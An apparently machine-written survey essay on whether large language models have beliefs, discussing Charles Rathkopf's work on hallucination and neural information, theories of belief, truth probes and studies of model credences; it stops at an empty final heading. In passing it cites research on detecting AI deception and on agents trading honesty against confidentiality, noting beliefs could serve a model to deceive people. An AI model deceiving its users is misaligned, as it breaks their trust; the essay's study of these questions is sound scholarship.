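# Charles Rathkopf and the question whether large language models have beliefs

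## What does it mean to ask whether a language model has beliefs?

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who use them often say that the model "thinks" or "knows" something, and philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions, above all those of belief, are ever literally true. Charles Rathkopf, a philosopher who writes on the mental states of these systems, is a research associate at the Institute of Neuroscience and Medicine of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. ABCD-J's *Charles Rathkopf* (2026), a profile on a research website, lists his fields as AI, neuroscience and philosophy. His publication list at PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes no title on LLM belief. The closest text is the abstract of his talk *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?* (2026),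 which defends the literal truth of some psychological descriptions of LLMs but does not mention belief.

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in 2023) explains that to believe something is roughly to take it to be true. This need not involve doubt or reflection. People believe that they have heads and, to borrow examples from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. The thing believed is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, so two people who sincerely say "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" share a belief. Producing true sentences is not enough for belief, since a railway timetable contains hundreds of them and has no beliefs. The question about LLMs is what more is needed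 and whether they have it.

### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of simple units, whose connections carry adjustable weights. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for one token in the light of the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for instance, attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". What comes out at the end is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

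P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model should assign most of the probability to "be". During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm goes through text containing up to trillions of words and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

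The network outputs only a probability distribution over tokens, and a separate procedure draws a token from it, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes. The procedure adds the token to the text, the network processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats. Because the draw is random, the same network can give different answers to the same question. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, and the procedure samples in proportion to these probabilities, about one run in five will answer "no". A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes, if it believes anything.

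Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, and use human rankings of its answers to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

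### Network, assistant and agent

"The model" can thus refer to several things, and it matters which of them is supposed to have the beliefs. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists candidates including the predictor, the instance and the conversation thread, and chooses the single interaction with a conversational model. A coarser division is enough for most purposes.

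The trained network is a set of weights, which are the same for every user and don't change during an ordinary conversation. If the network has beliefs, they must concern things it could have picked up in training, such as the capital of France. A chat assistant is that network after further training, used in a particular conversation. If a user says they have just put beer in the fridge, the assistant will probably answer accordingly for the rest of the chat, but this won't affect other users' chats with the same weights. An agent is a larger system in which software connects an LLM to tools, databases and often a memory. An agent connected to a camera in the fridge could check for beer, record what it found and order more.

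An argument about one of these may not apply to the others. The objection that an LLM has no contact with the world is stronger against the bare network than against the agent with the camera. If answers about the beer change from one chat to the next, that is a reason to doubt that the network has a stable belief about the beer, but hardly a reason to doubt that a single chat has one when its answers stay the same.

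### Three theories of belief

Schwitzgebel gives the example of a man who believes there is beer in the fridge. If he wants a beer, he goes to the fridge. If someone asks whether there is any, he says yes. If he learns that Jennifer is in the kitchen, he can infer that there is beer near her. If he opens the fridge and finds none, he is surprised. Hardly anyone would deny that he has this belief, but philosophers disagree about which facts make it true that he has it.

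Representationalists say that he has an internal state with the content *there is beer in the fridge*, and that this state plays the role of a belief in his thinking. To play that role, the state has to be available for planning, so that together with his thirst it sends him to the kitchen, and for inference, so that he can use it to draw conclusions from the news about Jennifer. If he only daydreamed that there was beer in the fridge, he would represent the same thing without believing it. Representationalists differ over what these states are like. Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others have compared them to maps. On Fred Dretske's account, a creature represents that something is so when one of its subsystems is in a certain state, and the subsystem's function is to enter that state only if the thing is so.

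To find out whether an LLM has beliefs, a representationalist would look at the network's internal activity. Millière and Buckner say that a pattern of activity must meet two conditions to count as a representation. It must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the pattern alters the output accordingly. Researchers check for the information with a probe, a small classifier that learns to identify a property from the internal activity. They check whether the system uses the information by altering the activity and seeing what the model then writes.

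A state that passes both tests may still not be a representation, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. The common solution is to appeal to the state's function, which depends on evolution in a frog and would depend on training in an LLM. In the fridge agent, a representationalist would therefore look for a pattern that tracks the beer, influences the agent's answers and orders, and counts as mistaken if it still indicates beer after someone has drunk the last bottle. They would also have to show that the pattern plays the role of a belief in the agent's reasoning, because a system can represent something without believing it.

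Dispositionalists, by contrast, hold that believing there is beer in the fridge just is being disposed to act and react in the ways listed above, whatever goes on inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. Early dispositionalists hoped to define each belief by outward behaviour alone. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm pressed the objection that what a believer does also depends on what else he believes and wants. A teetotaller may be just as sure about the beer but never go near the fridge. Later "liberal" dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, accept this. They include other mental states in the description, and they count dispositions to draw conclusions and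 to have feelings as well as dispositions to behave.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, points out that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action, a robot might believe things but a purely text-based model never could. If dispositions to use language suffice, a text-based model might have beliefs too. Tests of whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France would then include whether it consistently says so when asked directly, uses the fact when it is relevant to other questions, draws further conclusions from it, and rarely outputs anything that contradicts it. A model that answered the direct question correctly but then planned a trip on the assumption that Nice was the capital would not meet this demanding standard.

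Interpretationists agree that the pattern of behaviour is what counts, but they define belief in terms of an observer who tries to make sense of that pattern. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: applying the laws of physics to it, assuming that it will work as designed, and treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict in the first two ways but falls into a fairly simple pattern under the third. Nobody could calculate from the physics of a man's muscles that he will get up at half-time, walk past the cupboard and open the fridge. The prediction is easy if we assume that he wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. Dennett accepted that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs by this standard, a conclusion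 many people find hard to accept.

Researchers who study AI systems have found the intentional stance convenient. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses it as a working definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how LLM agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, reports that one can usually infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run and use it to predict the second half far better. The study makes no claim about mental states in the human sense, so it does not go as far as Dennett, who holds that having a belief is just fitting such a pattern.

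Beliefs have proved harder to identify than goals. *Trilemma* reports that the agents' chains of thought fluctuate considerably, so it is often hard to tell whether an agent holds a specific belief at a given moment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. Suppose a chat assistant insists that the fridge is empty after the user has said it is full. Perhaps it disbelieves the user, or perhaps it is playing a forgetful character. Dennett and his fellow interpretationist Donald Davidson both allowed that two incompatible interpretations can fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. This happens only in unusual cases with people, but it may happen fairly often with LLMs.

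Many philosophers would call themselves functionalists before they chose any of these labels. Functionalists identify a belief by its typical causes and effects. For example, looking into the fridge causes the belief that there is beer in it, and that belief, together with a desire for beer, causes an intention to go to the fridge. Functionalism is compatible with any of the theories above, so it does not settle the argument between them. It does show how odd a case the text-only model is, since the model lacks perception, one of the standard causes of belief.

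The three theories nearly always lead to the same answer about humans, because people who behave as if there were beer in the fridge also have something in their heads that represents it. An LLM might meet the conditions of one theory but not another. Some philosophers, such as Goldstein and Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine internal representations and then dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to starting with internal states. They consider the methods that match these states to beliefs and desires too fragile to use alone, and want researchers to ground them in behaviour. A representationalist can accept this advice about evidence and still hold that a belief is an inner state.

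### Consciousness and understanding

Whether LLMs have beliefs is a different question from whether they are conscious, that is, whether they have experiences, though people often confuse the two. The man in the fridge case still believes that there is beer in the fridge when he is in dreamless sleep and experiences nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) relies on a similar distinction. The paper defends ordinary talk of what LLMs know, believe and want as a legitimate starting point, open to correction, because one can understand those states without heavy metaphysical commitments. It advises greater caution about consciousness.

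Whether a believer must be capable of consciousness depends on the theory. Fodor's and Dretske's conditions don't include experience, and behaviour is enough for interpretationists and older, behavioural dispositionalists. Liberal dispositionalists also count dispositions to feel things, such as the man's surprise at the empty shelf. Schwitzgebel concludes that a being with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, a believer in some respects and not in others. Declan Smithies goes further, holding that to believe something is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it. On his view, a system without consciousness has no beliefs, however well it answers questions. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious, so they probably have no beliefs on Smithies's view and are probably in-between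 cases at best on Schwitzgebel's. Schwitzgebel proposes a new term, belief\*, for a state that has the behavioural and inferential features of belief, regardless of experience, though he expects people will soon stop pronouncing the asterisk.

Understanding a sentence does not amount to believing it, since a person can understand "there is beer in the fridge" and think it false. Still, if an LLM's words meant nothing, it would be hard to say which proposition the system was supposed to believe. But words can apparently have meaning even if the system producing them has no beliefs. Koch, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, holds that the names an LLM produces refer to real things because the system's design carries on human usage, and that the system needs no mental states for this. A model that translates the sentence about the beer into faultless German has shown some command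 of what the sentence means, but this leaves open whether it takes the sentence to be true.

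## What has Rathkopf written that bears on the question?

Searches of the web and preprint archives found no paper or post by Rathkopf on whether LLMs have beliefs. One may still exist, since his publication list on PhilPeople omits even his recent paper on AI hallucination. Judging by the abstract of his 2026 talk, he doesn't hold the deflationist view that all psychological descriptions of LLMs are misplaced. But someone could accept that a model literally recognises a pattern or solves a problem and still deny that it believes anything.

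His other relevant work is about the errors generative AI makes and, earlier, about what it takes to find information or mental states in a brain.

### What counts as a hallucination

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) asks how scientists can gain knowledge from generative AI models, which sometimes make things up. These models learn a distribution from training data and sample new, complex outputs from it. They include LLMs, but his two detailed cases are a model of molecules and a model of the weather.

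He defines a hallucination by three conditions. The output misrepresents its target, under the standard interpretation of outputs of that kind. The misrepresentation is non-strategic, an unintended by-product of generation. And it arises from the model's own generative activity rather than simply being taken from the training data or the input.

To take an example that is not Rathkopf's, suppose a user asks a chat assistant for research on sleep in bees, and the assistant supplies the author, title and journal of an article that does not exist. People read a citation as referring to a real article, so this one misrepresents. Nobody included it deliberately to help the user reason. It is a hallucination if it appeared in neither the training text nor the user's message. If the model had copied it from an inaccurate web page, Rathkopf would class it as an inherited error, though it would be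 just as false.

Rathkopf uses "non-strategic" to contrast hallucinations with idealisations, the distortions that scientists deliberately build into a model to make a problem tractable, as when a physicist ignores friction. Researchers know about an idealisation and adjust their conclusions. Rathkopf does not discuss lies told by the AI, though a reader might take "non-strategic" to exclude them too. Telling a lie from an honest mistake requires knowing what the speaker believes, but his contrast with idealisation does not. If the condition excludes only idealisations, the invented citation is a hallucination whether or not the assistant believed the article existed.

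He developed the definition against a rival from machine learning. Aithal and colleagues, who studied small image-generating models, count an output as a hallucination if it falls where real data are very rare:

H_ε(q) = {x | q(x) ≤ ε}

Here q(x) is the probability density of the real data at output x, and ε is a small threshold. They also detected such outputs by measuring how much the model's predictions vary while it generates them, which let them discard 95% of the hallucinations in their tests. Rathkopf thinks this is reasonable for artificial datasets, where researchers know the process that produced the data. But in real science, an output unlike anything in the data may be a discovery, and the filter would discard it. He concludes that outputs should be judged by whether they are right about the phenomenon the data came from, not by whether they resemble the training data.

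Belief has the same standard of correctness. The belief that there is beer in the fridge is false if the fridge is empty, however well it fits past experience. Rathkopf's account therefore removes one obstacle to treating LLM outputs as expressions of belief, because it explains how an output can be wrong about the world even though training rewarded only resemblance to existing text. But a false sentence in a railway timetable is also wrong about the world, and in both cases the standard may come entirely from the people who read the sentence.

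### Who makes an output a representation?

Rathkopf holds that whether an output functions as a representation "depends on our inferential practices", meaning the ways people draw conclusions from it. An output statistically resembles the training data but does not represent that data. It represents a protein or tomorrow's weather because scientists use it to reason about proteins or the weather.

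He illustrates the role of interpretation with a website that displays realistic pictures of cats, generated by a model trained on photographs of real cats. People normally assume that a photograph shows a particular animal in a particular place at a particular time. By that convention the pictures are misrepresentations, because the cats in them don't exist. Someone who can tell which pictures are synthetic could still safely use them to learn what cats generally look like, but the pictures would remain misrepresentations by the usual convention. Rathkopf compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. It remains an illusion even after someone has measured the lines.

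This explanation does not require the image model to have believed in the cat. But a system can have beliefs even if its outputs get their meaning from other people's conventions. Suppose a man sketches a map for a visitor and draws the station on the wrong side of the river. His pencil lines represent a station only because of how people read maps, but he also has a false belief about where the station is. A printing press that printed the same map would have no belief. Rathkopf's account applies equally well to the sketch and the printed map, so it does not settle which of them an LLM's answer resembles. Settling that would require examining the internal states and dispositions of the system that produced the answer, as Goldstein and Levinstein do, and Rathkopf's three conditions include neither.

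Rathkopf applies his claim to outputs and does not extend it to the activity inside the network. Someone else might, and hold that this activity too represents something only because researchers interpret it that way. The extended claim would be a serious problem for a representationalist who wanted to attribute beliefs to LLMs, since the man's belief about the station does not depend on a neuroscientist's reading of his brain. It would be less of a problem for an interpretationist. Rathkopf mentions that generative models learn "latent representations" of statistical structure, but this is the ordinary engineering term for a network's internal encodings, and he does not discuss whether they represent anything in the philosophical sense.

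Two of his passing remarks might look like arguments against belief. One, a footnote on the word "hallucination", has little bearing on the question. Rathkopf considers the word misleading, though too well established to replace, because generative models do not consciously perceive the world and so cannot misperceive it. But people can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without perceiving it, or that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey without having seen Trenton. The remark would matter to a philosopher such as Smithies, who ties belief to feelings of conviction, but even he would need the stronger premise that the model has no conscious experience of any kind.

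The other remark concerns parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. Rathkopf explains that in a traditional scientific model, researchers often know how each parameter relates to the system they are studying, so they can trace an error to a particular parameter and correct it. In a deep neural network, it is unclear whether individual parameters represent anything, so researchers can't trace errors this way. The network as a whole could still represent a great deal. Hardly anyone expects a single connection between two neurons to represent the beer in the fridge. Researchers who look for beliefs in LLMs generally don't look for them in individual parameters either. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, for example, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) search for belief-like representations in activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text.

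### Knowledge without a believing machine

Most of the hallucination paper is about knowledge, which ordinarily involves belief, but the beliefs in question are those of the models' users.

Rathkopf argues that no change of design will eliminate all hallucinations. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and no realistic dataset could determine which parts of that space correspond to real possibilities. A model that goes beyond its data will therefore sometimes be wrong. He also argues from geometry that, because real data tend to cluster on separate surfaces in a high-dimensional space, a model that interpolates between two surfaces can produce something that belongs to neither, such as an anatomically impossible hand. For LLMs, he cites other people's proofs. Even if these arguments succeed, they don't count against LLMs having beliefs,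 since a believer can be bound to make some mistakes.

Rathkopf reasons that if the model will always hallucinate, its reliability has to come from the procedure around it. His first case is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and the molecules they interact with. Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they have no stable shape, and the model tends to wrongly predict a compact, orderly one for them. Its developers reduced the problem by adding training examples in which another model had predicted loose loops for such stretches. They also had the system generate many candidate structures and rank them. The ranking penalises candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap, and it favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because disordered stretches are usually exposed.

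One part of AlphaFold 3, the confidence head, is trained to predict how far a generated structure will differ from the one found by experiment. It gives a score for the neighbourhood of each atom, and a low score means that scientists should not rely on that part of the structure. Rathkopf describes a low score as a note attached to the output about how to interpret it. He thinks users are entitled to rely on it because the developers checked, on proteins outside the generator's training data, that low scores pick out disordered stretches. This check is evidence that the score is a good guide to error, but he does not need to decide whether the score also amounts to a state of uncertainty in the system.

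The weather model, SEEDS, works differently. It starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512, each a complete map of possible weather on a future date. A single map can be a hallucination that combines physically incompatible values, such as a temperature and a pressure pattern that could not occur in the same column of air. Such maps do little damage if they are not too common and do not all err in the same direction. If 30 out of 100 maps show rain, the chance of rain is not necessarily 30%, because the maps are products of modelling choices and not random samples from nature. The developers therefore had to correct for bias and test the resulting probabilities against weather data they had held back.

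Rathkopf does not apply this point to LLMs, but a similar caution seems right for them. If a chat assistant answers "yes" to a question in 80 runs out of 100, we can't conclude that it is 80% confident. A sampling setting can raise or lower that share without changing the network. Even if the model proved right in about 80% of such cases, that would show only that the share of answers is a good guide to the facts. The SEEDS team showed the same thing about their maps, and nobody infers from this that SEEDS has a degree of confidence in rain.

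Rathkopf relies on reliabilism to treat these procedures as sources of knowledge. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief can be warranted because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot certify the process. For Rathkopf, the process is the whole workflow, including the filters and warnings, and the believer is the scientist at the end of it. Similarly, a person can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without assuming that the thermometer has beliefs.

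The philosopher Ramón Alvarado has objected to this style of argument that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, and that neural networks are too opaque for researchers to find out. Rathkopf replies that researchers need to know in what conditions errors occur, and enough about the subject to catch them or allow for them, but need not trace an error to its source inside the network. He concedes that without such knowledge of the subject, a reliable workflow may be impossible. This seems a good answer for proteins, where experiments supply independent evidence of the right structure. But his account deliberately avoids depending on what goes on inside the model, so it does not settle whether LLMs have beliefs.

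### Reading minds from brain activity

Rathkopf's work on neuroscience bears more closely on the internal evidence. Suppose researchers scan volunteers looking at pictures of faces and houses, and train a program to tell from a new scan which kind of picture the person is seeing. It is not obvious whether they have read anyone's mind. In *Can We Read Minds by Imaging Brains?* (2023), Rathkopf and his co-authors hold that one must understand both the state of the technology and the concept of mind reading to say whether brain imaging will soon make mind reading possible. They begin with what they call a categorical explication of the concept, meant to settle what counts as mind reading.

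Their subject is human brains, but anyone who trains a probe on an LLM needs a similar explication. Even if a program can classify sentences as true or false from the network's activity, it takes an argument to show that it has decoded a belief. LLM researchers are also in a worse position than neuroscientists, who can check their program against volunteers' reports of what they saw, and no one doubts that the volunteers have minds. AlphaFold 3's predictions can likewise be checked against experiments. To validate a belief detector for LLMs in the same way, researchers would need cases in which they already knew what the model believed, but whether it believes anything is still in dispute.

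In *Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), Rathkopf considers people who act through a device that decodes their brain activity. If a robotic arm controlled in this way injures someone, he argues, we should judge the case as we judge actions with ordinary, if complicated, tools. He thinks it is confused to require that we find out whether the device decoded the user's intention correctly before we can blame the user. The intentions here are human, so the argument has no direct consequence for the mental states of AI.

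### Two kinds of information

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both talk freely about the information in a network. *What Kind of Information Is Brain Information?* (2020) deals with an ambiguity in the word "information". In the quantitative sense, information is the amount, usually measured in bits, by which a signal reduces uncertainty. In the semantic sense, information has a content, such as *there is beer in the fridge*. Rathkopf sets out the justification for a popular view that the semantic notion suits neural activity at a high level of organisation and the quantitative notion suits activity at a low level.

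Belief requires content, so knowing how many bits of information a signal carries is never enough to show that a system has a belief. The same one bit could tell you whether there is beer in the fridge or whether the kitchen light is on.

The numbers also have a peculiarity that Rathkopf examines in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity* (2017). Neurophysiologists try to measure how much information single neurons transmit, and he asks whether the results describe magnitudes like those in the rest of natural science. He argues that they have a "relativistic character". The standard formula for the information that a response R carries about a stimulus S, which does not come from his abstract, shows one way in which this can happen:

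I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus before anyone looks at the neuron, and H(S | R) is what remains afterwards. If a neuron distinguishes two pictures perfectly, no uncertainty remains. When the experimenter shows each picture half the time, that neuron carries one bit. When the experimenter shows one of them nine times out of ten, the initial uncertainty is lower, and the same neuron carries only about 0.47 bits.

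The same arithmetic applies to an LLM. If some pattern of activity perfectly separates true sentences from false ones, it carries one bit of information when half of the test sentences are true and 0.47 bits when nine in ten are, though the network is the same. Whether the network believes that Paris is the capital of France can hardly depend on which other sentences a researcher put in the test. So this amount of information can't measure how firmly a model believes something.

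*Modest and Immodest Neural Codes* (2019), a short commentary that Rathkopf co-wrote, contains perhaps the most useful distinction for the debate about LLMs. It responds to the neuroscientist Romain Brette, who criticizes the idea that neurons use codes. The commentators reply that Brette's arguments work only against "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, and not against "modest" codes, which neurons themselves may learn. However, they expect modest codes to explain only a modest amount.

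A successful probe raises the same issue for language models, which Rathkopf and his co-author do not discuss. With the probe, a researcher can sort true sentences from false ones by looking at the network's activity. The pattern in that activity could be an immodest code, useful to the researcher but irrelevant to everything the network does, unless a further test shows that the network uses it too.

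## What does the evidence show, and can a model partly believe something?

Anyone looking for beliefs inside an LLM needs criteria for when a pattern of activity counts as a belief, beyond helping a probe sort sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) set four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

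Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in a model that seems to mark sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is that the marks be mostly correct on topics where the model ought to know the answer. A pattern that marked "Penguins can fly" as true as often as "Paris is the capital of France" would fail. They include this requirement because they want beliefs to explain why LLMs perform so well. They leave out disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, because nobody could score the answers.

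Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If the pattern marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and its marks should stay consistent for longer sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Rewording a sentence should not change its mark, so a pattern would fail if it marked "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true but "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false.

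Uniformity requires the same pattern to mark truth across all subjects. A pattern that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth in different ways for different subjects, and it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. We credit people with beliefs without requiring their brains to meet a similar condition.

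The use requirement is that the network draws on the pattern when it computes its output, in the way one draws on a belief. If researchers push the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model's advice for a rainy day stays the same, the pattern fails this requirement. The test is hard to apply because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. True beliefs would help a model both to inform people and to deceive them, but its outputs would be very different in the two cases.

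No single condition is enough. On any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and widely believed. Coherence does not rule these out. For any sentence x and any property P,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

For any given property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is always 1. A probe that had learned to detect "true and widely believed" would therefore pass this coherence test as well as one that had learned to detect truth.

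### What probes have found

The conditions grew out of the failure of earlier probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of probe on Meta's LLaMA 30b. One kind, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, is trained on sentences that people have labelled true or false. These probes were right about scientific facts 81% to 83% of the time, although they had been trained only on other subjects. The researchers then tried negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Five of the six probes tested on negations did worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would fail this way, since it would mark the sentence about the earth as true. Training on negated sentences from another subject raised accuracy only to between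 53% and 63%.

The other kind of probe, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that gives a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ probabilities that add up to 1, and it pays a penalty for sitting on the fence:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The probes achieved a very low penalty but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. They had mostly learned to spot the word "not". At two of the three layers tested, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of about 0.97 or more, and sentences with a negation an average below 0.04.

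These results are stronger evidence against the probes than against the model, which might have had beliefs that the probes missed. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that even an accurate probe may not reveal beliefs. They imagine a forecaster who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing every tip, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or use them when he buys shares.

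The failures prompted other researchers to look for patterns that still track truth when statements are negated. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity, though they expect better methods to find more uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these patterns, by swapping the supposed codes for true and false and checking whether it became worse at judging statements. Herrmann and Levinstein thought such tests promising, but none yet covered a wide range of tasks.

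A pattern that carries information about truth might still not be a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, note that a probe could also predict whether sentences are true if the model had desires about them and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with their truth. So it matters that the network uses the pattern as a belief, since it could also use a pattern that encodes desire.

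### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside the network partly because they thought an LLM's behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, rely on behaviour alone. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases of each of three uncertain questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision.

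Most of the decisions came in three versions that should lead to the same choice. In one, the instruction might be to act if the probability is above one third. In another, a missed case might count as twice as bad as a false alarm. The third might be a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. If the probability is p, the expected gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third.

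Smolin and Wilder assume that behind all 16 answers to a case there is one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. When a prompt asks for a probability, the answer should scatter around z. When it asks for a decision, the probability P of a "yes" should depend on z in this way:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)], with β > 0

Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. α and β differ between prompts. Together they determine the value of z at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and β determines how sharply it switches. The researchers estimate α and β from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer z from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. For example, if the answers about a patient imply a degree of belief of 15%, a model that follows instructions should recommend a test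 when the threshold is 5% or 10%, but not when it is 20% or 33%.

In the study, predictions of the most capable models' yes-or-no answers had an AUC above 0.90. The AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a case in which the model answered "yes" above one in which it answered "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the predictions were right. On a related measure that also covers numerical answers, highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing for a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions of decisions remained accurate even when the researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of question and applied it to the third.

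Weaker models were less consistent. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Interpretationists can take this as good evidence of belief, but others will find it less convincing. A simple program could calculate a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and derive all 16 answers from the result. It would pass the test perfectly, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. An LLM goes well beyond such a program, since the same model shows the same coherence about kidneys, werewolves and experiments. However, the study covers only isolated yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

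The results also bear on whose beliefs these might be. The researchers had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two chats with the same network can end up with different degrees of belief about the same patient, much as two doctors with the same training might.

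### Confidence and partial belief

The hidden number z is meant to be a credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition. Having a low credence is different from only partly having a belief. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that it will rain, says so whenever anyone asks, takes an umbrella, and accepts or refuses bets accordingly. She fully has a moderate credence. Her neighbour says that it will certainly rain and then hangs out his washing. He claims a credence of 100% but is only partly disposed to act as if he had it. In the same way, a capable model that consistently treats a patient's risk as 15% is closer to fully having a credence than a weak model that says 95% and then acts as if the risk were 20%.

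Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods can measure an LLM's credences, even if it has some. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But sampling is random, so the model might have given a different figure. Another method is to ask a question many times and count the answers. The sampling setting that can skew such a count is called the temperature, T. If the network gives token k a raw score xₖ, its probability is

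pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and "yes" has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the whole distribution. But they see no explanation of why the proportion of "yes" answers should then match the model's confidence.

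One could also read probabilities directly from the network's output, but these are probabilities of tokens, and a credence is about a proposition. One might add the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", since all three express agreement. But if "yes" gets 70% and "probably" gets 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of confidence. The probabilities also change when someone rephrases the question.

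Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these problems because they treat each answer as imperfect evidence of the credence, not as the credence itself. They also find that, for the best models, a single stated probability predicts the other answers over 90% as well as all the available answers together. So asking a capable model how confident it is may work better than Keeling and Street feared. But Keeling and Street's deeper worry remains, because they take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and a number that fits the behaviour need not correspond to any such state. In 2024 they judged it plausible that LLMs have credences, but thought the evidence inconclusive.

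### Choices without reliable reasons

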